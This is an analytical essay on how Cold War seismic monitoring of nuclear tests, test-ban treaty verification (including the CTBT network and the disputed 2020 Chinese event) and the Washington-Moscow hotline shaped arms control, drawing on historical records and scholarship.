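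GNOME also embarrassed supporters of a ban. Seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometres, when the bomb was only 350 metres down, and misplaced it on the map. Under the inspection rules the Soviets had proposed, the event would have counted as an earthquake, so no inspector could have visited.

### From twenty inspections to none

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had two big questions left for their leaders: how many inspections to allow and how long to pause small tests. A summit in Paris that May was supposed to deal with them, but it collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Talks went on without much progress, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a huge new series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time.

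| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| 1961 | 20, later 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wanted inspections | None |

The United States originally based its figures on a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events, as the negotiator Arthur Dean explained in a letter forwarded by the State Department (Dean 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists had said their country would have no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, while the American estimate of up to 100 gave 20. Dean could lower the number in 1962 because new American research had shown that fewer events would go unidentified.

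By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. At one inspection for every five events, that meant two or three inspections a year, which is what Khrushchev offered in December. The United States had a reasonable argument for more, because it had just dropped the 4.75 threshold and so also had to worry about smaller events, which are more numerous. Dean also argued that three inspections would in practice mean one, since a government would be reluctant to use up its last. Even so, the Americans were now asking to inspect a much larger share of the suspicious events than before, at least among the large ones.

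A simple calculation shows how much seven inspections a year would have improved the chance of catching a secret test, compared with three. Suppose there are 15 suspicious events in a year, one of them a test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test when they visit. Three inspections would catch it 20 per cent of the time and seven would catch it 47 per cent of the time. If three of the 15 events were tests, three inspections would have a 52 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven would have an 88 per cent chance. The second pair of figures is more relevant because a country usually needs several tests to develop a weapon. Seven inspections were clearly better, but a Soviet leader who feared exposure would have found even three risky.

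The two sides also misunderstood each other about how many inspections the Americans had offered to accept. Khrushchev believed Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that two to four might be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and Kennedy backed him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev replied in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered two or three only because he wanted an agreement.

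Private talks followed that month. The Soviets handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and both sides exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites for sealed automatic stations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings. The Americans thought as few as seven of these "black boxes" on Soviet territory might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three. The Soviets ended the talks on 31 January. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was prepared to go down to six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

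Khrushchev may never have wanted any inspectors. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, predicted in July 1962 that Khrushchev would accept at most one or two visits a year, and probably none, because he was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. Khrushchev's memoirs support this explanation. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

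### The treaty without a control system

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the air, at sea and in space, and for the first time he did not also insist on a pause in underground tests. Three weeks earlier, Kennedy had announced talks in Moscow as a step towards a comprehensive ban. By the time the American and British teams met in London, they planned to discuss a comprehensive ban with the Soviets at least long enough to show that they still preferred it, according to Harriman's *Telegram 233 from London, July 12*.

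Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened by withdrawing even the two or three inspections, though he would still accept black boxes. When Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev said this was like a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Yet in the same meeting he offered to let Western inspectors watch railway junctions, ports and airfields, but not missile bases, for signs of a surprise attack, provided that Soviet inspectors could do the same in the West. He seems to have objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspection itself.

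The American delegation had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said all of theirs were unavailable. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, working from a draft the West had proposed the previous August, and foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, regard it as the first important arms control treaty between the Cold War rivals. The treaty has five short articles and no control system. Underground tests remain legal as long as their radioactive debris stays inside the testing country.

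After five years of work on a monitoring network, the governments signed a treaty that did not use it. The politics-first side can reasonably claim this as a success, since the deal came quickly once leaders wanted one after the Cuban missile crisis. But monitoring still influenced what they signed. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each country could detect most tests from outside. It did not ban underground tests, because Western governments thought they could not detect most of those from outside.

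### Would a full ban have passed?

The best argument for the tools-first side comes from Richards and Zavales, who conclude that the 170-station network, which was never built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The United States was asking for magnitude 4, so the network would have exceeded the stated need roughly tenfold. They base this on a comparison with the modern international system, which detects more with 50 main stations than experts in 1960 expected from all 170.

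This makes the technical objection to a full ban look weak in hindsight, but it doesn't show that the network could have led to a full ban in 1963. In 1960 the Soviets expected the first phase of installation alone to take about four years. Even if work had begun soon after the conference, analysts would have had little time to learn from the results. They would also have started with the first-movement method, which turned out to be very unreliable. And building posts on Soviet territory required Soviet consent, which Moscow was offering only as part of a treaty.

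If the network had somehow existed, it would probably have helped most in getting Moscow to agree. Khrushchev said repeatedly that he would sign a full ban without inspectors. The network would have left hardly any ambiguous events to inspect, so the West would have had much less reason to demand inspections, and Khrushchev could have kept his missile sites secret.

Washington would have been harder to satisfy. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country could keep its nuclear superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". They objected to stopping tests at all, and better monitoring could not have met that objection. The Chiefs endorsed even the limited treaty only on four conditions, the first of which was an extensive programme of underground testing. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, set much the same condition.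 His counterpart at Livermore, John Foster, opposed the treaty outright, as did Teller. A full ban would have ended the underground testing that had secured the support of the Chiefs and Bradbury.

The Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes for a two-thirds majority, so it would have failed if 15 of its supporters had changed sides. The Joint Chiefs backed this treaty, and the same margin might not have been enough if they had opposed it. Richards and Zavales themselves think that a full ban would have lacked the votes even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

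Some of that opposition, however, came from the faulty seismology. For four years, senators had heard official witnesses underestimate what monitoring could do. In March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that a cavity could weaken a signal 200-fold. Better evidence might have won over senators who wanted a ban but feared Soviet cheating, and the Chiefs would then have had to defend continued testing on its own merits. Kennedy could have responded with a government study which had found that the tests of the previous four years had not substantially changed the strategic balance.

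American behaviour also fits both explanations for demands for verification. As monitoring improved, the White House cut its demands from 20 inspections to seven and from 21 manned posts on Soviet territory to eight or ten, which suggests that its concern was sincere. Teller and his allies shifted their objections from the limits of the network to tests hidden in underground cavities, and in 1963 they opposed even a treaty that still allowed underground testing. Better monitoring could persuade the White House but not Teller's group, which probably had enough influence in the Senate in 1963 to stop a full ban.

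The spring of 1960 looks more like a missed opportunity than 1963 does. Both governments had accepted a threshold, the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground, and the remaining disputes were over numbers that the Americans had badly overestimated. Accurate seismology might have settled those disputes before the Paris summit, but Eisenhower would still have needed the Senate's approval, and better seismology would not have prevented the U-2 incident.

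## Whether seismic monitoring paid off after 1963

The argument over the Geneva network prompted the United States to spend far more on seismology than it ever had. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve the monitoring of underground tests, and it reported in March 1959. National support for pure seismology in the United States was then about $0.7 million a year. The panel outlined budgets of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the government did spend the money for seismology, roughly a 25-fold increase.

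### Project Vela and the standard network

The resulting research programme, Project Vela, began in 1959 under the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its most useful product was probably the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Observatories had rarely shared their seismic records before, but the new stations all recorded continuously in the same format. The United States needed permission from the host governments but not from the Soviet Union. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden detected the first Soviet underground test, in October 1961, and analysts apparently recognised it as a nuclear explosion.

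Vela also produced some of the research that let American negotiators ask for fewer inspections in 1962. Earlier estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for Soviet tests relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Newer data lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4 from 600 to about 170.

The programme improved the instruments too. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise. Another method was to add together the records from many seismometers at one site, which builds up the signal while partly cancelling the noise. If the noise at each instrument is independent, clarity improves with the square root of the number of instruments. The Berkner Panel wanted to go from 10 seismometers per site to 100, which would make a site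 about 3.2 times as sensitive, enough to detect events half a magnitude unit smaller.

The United States later paid for a very large site of this kind in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. It had 22 clusters of seismometers spread over 110 kilometres. NORSAR, the research institute that ran it, then developed a much smaller design that became a model for stations in other countries, according to three of its scientists (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*).

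The most important advance was the use of surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1963 seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from explosions of similar strength. An American test in the Aleutian Islands then produced surface waves of magnitude 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equally strong P-waves would have produced about 6.1. With the standard network, analysts could identify about 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be explosions. They identified the rest by comparing surface waves with P-waves.

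The network's earthquake records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s, so the investment would have had some value even if no government had signed another test ban. That is a good reason to build early tools that have a second use, although few will have one as valuable as this.

Although monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s, governments did not finish a full test ban treaty until 1996. In the meantime, the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty on conditions that included better monitoring and continued underground testing, so Washington paid for both. The tests gave seismologists most of the data they needed, so monitoring improved partly because there was no ban.

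American objections to a full test ban also changed. The Reagan administration, which set aside talks on a ban in 1982, still complained about verification but increasingly argued that the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. This is what we would expect if Myrdal's charge about excuses were right, though the shift came from a new administration with different views rather than from one government changing its reasons.

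### The dispute over Soviet yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size were easy to detect by then but hard to measure, because the same explosion produces stronger seismic waves in the hard, cool rock of East Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

By the formulas seismologists later published for the two sites, a 150-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in East Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the 150-kiloton limit. American officials knew this and corrected for it, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. Even a perfect correction would leave random error, so a country that always tested exactly at the limit would appear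 to break it about half the time.

In 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

The treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration, which could have narrowed the technical dispute. But the exchange was to take place only when the treaty was ratified, and the United States would not ratify it, partly because it doubted the Soviet yields. The dispute therefore lasted for more than a decade.

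The first breakthrough came in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and three around the American one in Nevada. American scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous summer, so at first the scientists had no Soviet tests to record. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during each test. They did record American tests, earthquakes and, in September 1987, chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons that the American and Soviet teams set off for calibration.

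The stations never measured a Soviet nuclear test, but they showed that seismic waves travelled very efficiently through the rock near the site, which supported the case for a larger correction. They also showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near its most important test site, which it had refused to do without a treaty for most of the previous thirty years. It is hard to say how much the scientists achieved by themselves, because Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted to show that a test ban was possible.

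The two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. American and Soviet teams measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one in East Kazakhstan on 14 September, both planned to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments on the surface measured how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which was used to calculate the yield. Both sides also used distant seismometers, and for the Soviet test the seismic estimates agreed well with the measurements in the ground.

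This gave American analysts a Soviet test of known size to calibrate their estimates against. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, including the right to make such measurements at large tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then each side had conducted about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from SWP, a German foreign policy institute.

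The experiment solved the narrow problem it was designed for. The cable works only if someone knows where the bomb will be and can drill beside it, so it could not help catch a secret test under a full ban. Critics of the Reagan administration suspected that the administration favored the method partly for this reason. US-Soviet relations had also improved a great deal before the experiment, and Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty eight months earlier.

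### Twenty years of design before a treaty

Meanwhile, other seismologists had been designing a network for a treaty that nobody was close to signing. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system, and they wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, as one of its members recounts (Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*). The group's task was to specify a global network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data.

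The group included both American and Soviet scientists. It kept working after their governments' talks on a full ban lapsed in 1980, probably because the group had no authority to decide whether a ban was desirable or whether anyone had broken one. At first, analysts at each station read the arrival times and sizes of waves off their records by eye and sent them by telex through the links that weather services used. They would send a full recording only if someone asked for it.

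The Group of Scientific Experts then carried out three global tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Test | Data exchanged | Where analysts processed the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Brief measurements of each signal, mostly over weather-service links | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | The same measurements plus full recordings, about 3 megabytes a day | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
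| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from a planned 58 main stations, with 93 supporting stations | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The first test showed that countries on both sides of the Cold War could exchange data in a common format. The second showed that they could send full recordings fast enough to be useful, but the group then dropped its plan for several equal centres in favour of a single one. In the third test, more than 50 countries provided stations, data or staff. The centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events in about five years, or more than 50 a day. Its software then went to the permanent centre in Vienna.

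Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Ringdal and colleagues describe this as a "window of political opportunity" and say that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work. They took part in that work, so they have reason to value it highly. But the treaty's seismic network closely resembles the one the group was already testing, and it seems unlikely that diplomats could have designed such a system from scratch in under three years.

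The Group of Scientific Experts' early work on a seismic network is the best evidence so far for the tools-first argument about timing. The political opening for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was short. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 only three years after its text was finished. If negotiators had needed another five years to agree on a network, they might not have got a treaty at all. But the group didn't create the opening. It had existed for fourteen years when the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and the end of the Cold War explains much better why serious negotiations became possible.

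### The treaty's network and its record

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete. It will include 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. Another 11 stations will detect underwater sound, 60 will detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 will detect radioactive particles or gases with the support of 16 laboratories. The radioactivity stations matter because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear.

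A staff in Vienna processes the data, but member states decide for themselves whether an event looks like a violation. Once the treaty is in force, any member state can request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve. This settled the argument of 1958 by giving no state a veto without making inspections automatic.

The primary stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the system, gives a more cautious limit of about 500 tons of TNT for recognising a nuclear test anywhere in the world. Its head, Robert Floyd, says this is roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

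The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was probably smaller than one kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. This record is good, but it didn't test the system very hard, because North Korea announced its explosions and used the same site each time. India's 1998 tests were a harder case. Stations easily detected the main explosions of 11 May, but seismologists found no signal from two much smaller ones that India said it had set off two days later.

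The network has also helped clear a country of suspicion. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Seismologists used the recordings to show that the event was under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and that it looked like an earthquake. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear test.

None of this has brought the treaty into force. By July 2026 it had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO, but to take effect it needs ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear technology when it was negotiated. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations can operate without the treaty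 in force, but nobody can order an inspection until it takes effect.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The lack of inspections became important in 2026. On 30 October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon played this down. Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using cavities to hide its testing.

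Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quickly publicised this as a rebuttal of the accusation. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said eleven days after Floyd's response that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. The station is about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, and Yeaw was almost certain that the event was "a singular explosion". In a second statement the same day as Yeaw's, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two events 12 seconds apart, but that they were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from the network's data alone.

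These statements are compatible, but they show how easily a government can misuse a detection limit. Finding nothing that resembled a nuclear test is little evidence against a test too small for the network to recognise. The ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The waves from the 2020 event were about 140 times smaller than those from the weakest of these tests.

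The State Department puts the apparent yield at 10 tons. The formula for East Kazakhstan gives about 5 tons for the same magnitude, which is reasonably close for a formula based on a different site and much larger explosions. SWP argues that if China muffled the explosion in a cavity, the true yield would have been at least 20 to 40 times greater, or 200 to 400 tons, and that such a large yield points to a nuclear test. This argument is circular because the figure of 200 to 400 tons assumes the explosion was muffled. A chemical explosion of 5 or 10 tons in solid rock could have produced a signal of the same size.

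The SWP paper also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. But Floyd's two locations are about 60 kilometres apart. Errors in locating such weak events can be large, so a collapse is still possible, but the distance hardly supports it. Yeaw's description of a single explosion is also hard to reconcile with the two that SWP describes.

NORSAR's analysts found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. They could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. allegation of a Chinese nuclear test, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Satellite images did not settle the matter either (CSIS, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). The event may have been an explosion, but it seems that nobody outside a few governments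 has good evidence that it was nuclear.

Inspectors might have found such evidence by looking for radioactive gas or a fresh cavity. In November 2026 Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant about a CTBTO exercise in Namibia, in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection of an imaginary test. The United States has meanwhile been setting off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Unlike an inspection, that work doesn't require China's consent.

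States could also agree on voluntary measures at their test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Campaigners proposed this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) renewed the proposal. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada site, but both countries declined.

### Whether the network explains the restraint

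The network does very well on the first two of the three measures of success. The CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities by 2026, and governments use the data regularly. The third measure, its effect on what states do, is less clear. Since 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have acknowledged conducting nuclear tests, and none of them signed the treaty. Countries had conducted more than 2,000 tests before then.

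The network cannot have caused the original halt in testing, because the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the prototype centre opened. Their reasons included the end of the Cold War and public opposition. The United States also has less need to test than its rivals. It carried out 1,054 tests, compared with China's 45, and now spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year maintaining its warheads with simulations and laboratory experiments. SWP expects that China and Russia would gain more than the United States from resuming tests.

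Monitoring may still have helped the halt last. Every recent accusation against China and Russia concerns very small explosions, and a government that wanted to test at several kilotons would have to expect the network to detect it. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that found tests below 100 tons useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. If China has been cheating, the risk of detection has probably kept it to tests from which it learns less. If it has not, the network has helped make large-scale cheating an unrealistic fear, though its data could not dispel the suspicion about 2020.

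That benefit depends on governments continuing to pay for the stations. The United States still owed its 2026 contribution in August, according to SWP. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that month that funding problems were threatening global monitoring.

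## Whether hotlines are used in a crisis

Unlike a seismometer, a hotline helps only if one leader decides to send a message and another decides to answer it, so a hotline in working order can still be useless in a crisis.

The first hotline, between Washington and Moscow, took five years to arrange. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, suggested to officials in Washington that the two leaders have a direct link. Gorkin later put the idea to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both showed interest. Many officials were less keen. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) reports that people in the State Department feared the president would talk to the Soviet leader without their knowledge, and that the chairman of the Joint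 Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the Soviet Union would discuss it only as part of general disarmament.

The Cuban missile crisis that October changed their minds. Some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram, and could only hope the messenger who collected them would go straight to the Western Union office. Khrushchev resorted to broadcasting a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow. The United States renewed its proposal in December, and the Soviet Union surprised Washington by accepting it in April 1963. The link began working on 30 August.

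Politics caused most of the delay, since the link needed only leased cables and existing machines. The link is therefore a poor example of a tool that takes so long to build that governments must start early.

### How the link worked

The hotline connected teletypes, machines that print what an operator types on another machine far away, though people often imagine it as a red telephone. Officials rejected a telephone because a leader might lose his temper or an interpreter might make a mistake, whereas a written message gave both sides time to think. Each government wrote in its own language, and translators worked at the receiving end.

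The hotline's machines sent 66 words a minute. In 1967 the average American message was 167 words long and took about two and a half minutes to send, while the average Soviet message was 99 words long and took about one and a half. People caused much longer delays. On 6 June that year, the Soviet message was sent about ten hours after the Soviet leaders decided what to say, and Johnson's reply took another five.

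The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. A bulldozer driver in Denmark reportedly cut the cable in 1965, a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and a thief stole 20 feet of it, apparently without knowing what it was. The two governments agreed in 1971 to switch to satellites, which took over in January 1978. They agreed to add fax in 1984, turned off the teletypes in 1988 and added email in 2008. These upgrades made the link more dependable in peacetime, but Miller cites older studies that cast doubt on whether it would survive anything more than a very limited nuclear war.

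### What the messages of 1967 show

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War. The best documented is the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed the Arab side and the United States was close to Israel, so each superpower worried that the other would enter the war.

*Call me, maybe?*, by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, finds little evidence on whether hotlines are effective. In the full study, the researchers classed 85.7 per cent of the 1967 messages as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats or escalation and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear in purpose.

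Those percentages match 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21. Simon and Simon count only 20, of which 19 passed between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson. The other was a copy of a telegram from the American secretary of state. With so few messages, reclassifying three of the 18 crisis-management messages would cut their share to 71 per cent. The count also weights all messages equally, whether they are routine updates or ultimatums.

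Classifying the messages also takes a lot of judgement. In the first one, on 5 June, Kosygin called for an end to the fighting and hinted that Washington should restrain Israel. Judged by its wording, this was crisis management. But Simon and Simon (2017) suspect that Soviet leaders drafted it before the war began, to buy time for the Arab armies. It was vague, lacked urgency, and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon 2020) treats the same message as an attempt to establish trust and describes the Soviet leaders as feeling "burning urgency". If the same two specialists can read one message so differently, the percentages deserve little weight.

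The most dangerous message came on 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing into Syria. Kosygin warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take any necessary action, including military, and that a clash between the superpowers could end in catastrophe. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later summed it up as "if you want war, you will get war". Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but made no threat in his reply. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and Israel stopped its advance, having by then captured the Golan Heights.

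Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the same exchange might have prevented a confrontation. Both could be right, because the link carried the threat and then Johnson's assurances that Israel was about to stop. The Soviet Union could also have sent its ultimatum by other means. The hotline's speed had a drawback, though, because the leaders finished their exchange before a Soviet intelligence officer met an American official for lunch, with orders to sound out how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened.

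Two less dramatic episodes provide better evidence that the link affected what a government did. On 6 June Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the war, and told Kosygin to check where the American aircraft carriers were. The Soviets asked their ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. American diplomats had already made the same complaint in Moscow with little effect. Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft he was sending would only investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The Soviets or Egyptians could easily have misread the flights otherwise, although nobody knows whether they would have responded with force.

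Neither government used the hotline, however, during the three weeks when the war could still have been prevented. Kosygin and Johnson wrote to each other in late May, but through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Kosygin did not answer Johnson's last letter.

### Does using the line signal trust?

By the late 1960s the two governments' ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon argue in a 2020 article that the choice of channel is itself a message, because a leader who uses the hotline acts as if he trusts his rival and invites the rival to do the same. They expect this to work if both leaders think they are in a crisis, keep the exchange private between themselves, and do not already trust each other personally.

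Their other case is the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had got on well at two summits. They sent each other 30 messages that month, only eight of them by hotline. Brezhnev first used it on 23 October, after Israel broke a ceasefire that the superpowers had arranged. Five messages passed that day and three more on 26 and 27 October. This fits the theory quite well, since Brezhnev turned to the hotline when he was losing his personal trust in Nixon.

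But the worst moment came between those two sets of messages. On 24 October Brezhnev suggested through ordinary channels that Soviet troops might go to the Middle East alone if the Americans would not join them, and the United States responded by putting its forces on higher alert. Neither side used the hotline then, when any special power it had to create trust would have been most useful.

Simon and Simon acknowledge that they studied only crises that the superpowers managed successfully, which they consider reasonable at an early stage of research. Their cases therefore cannot show whether the hotline made success more likely. Their theory is also hard to disprove, because they count polite hotline messages as trust and say that trust had run out when Kosygin issued an ultimatum. A simpler explanation is that leaders used the link to stress that a message was urgent and came from the top,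 which would account for both the threats and the reassurances.

### Carter and Brezhnev

President Carter tested the hotline's limits by using it for matters other than superpower emergencies. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, found ten messages between him and Brezhnev, and perhaps two more whose text is unavailable. They fall into six exchanges, all of which Carter started.

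| Date | Subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons | Replied through diplomats |
| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Cordial reply by hotline |
| February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Dismissive reply by hotline |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Angry reply by hotline |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Angry reply by hotline |
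| December 1980 | Possible Soviet intervention in Poland | None |

Carter's advisers had told him that the link was for crises. His first message was friendly, but it shocked the Soviets, who privately asked him not to use the link that way again. His message on Afghanistan was, by his own account, the toughest he sent as president, and he then discussed Brezhnev's answer on television. The last message was only 134 words long and gave notice of a public statement about Poland.

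Simon and Simon think Brezhnev kept answering Carter to preserve the link, and felt free to ignore him once he had lost the 1980 election. That is plausible, but they also admit that Brezhnev had little to gain by replying to the message on Poland. Their broader claim is that improper use weakens the habits that make the link work. The Lebanon exchange counts against this because it broke the rule about emergencies and still went well. Both leaders wanted the violence there to end, and Carter asked for help instead of making demands. The later exchanges went badly mainly because the two governments wanted opposite things. Carter's use of the link also didn't stop later governments from maintaining and improving it.

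### When nobody called or nobody answered

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Neither side is known to have used the hotline during the exercise. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding only if at least one side realises that there may be one, and American leaders did not know that anyone in Moscow was frightened. A government that suspects a surprise attack may also not want to reveal its suspicion to the suspected attacker.

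On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and realised that something had gone wrong. The two armies had a working hotline, but reportedly neither used it, even though Pakistan was said to be preparing to strike back. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. Not using the hotline was a serious failure, because accidental launches are one of the main reasons for having one. The nearest example of success is from December 1984, when a Soviet missile strayed into Finland. Moscow supposedly used the hotline to warn Washington, but the story seems to come from a British tabloid.

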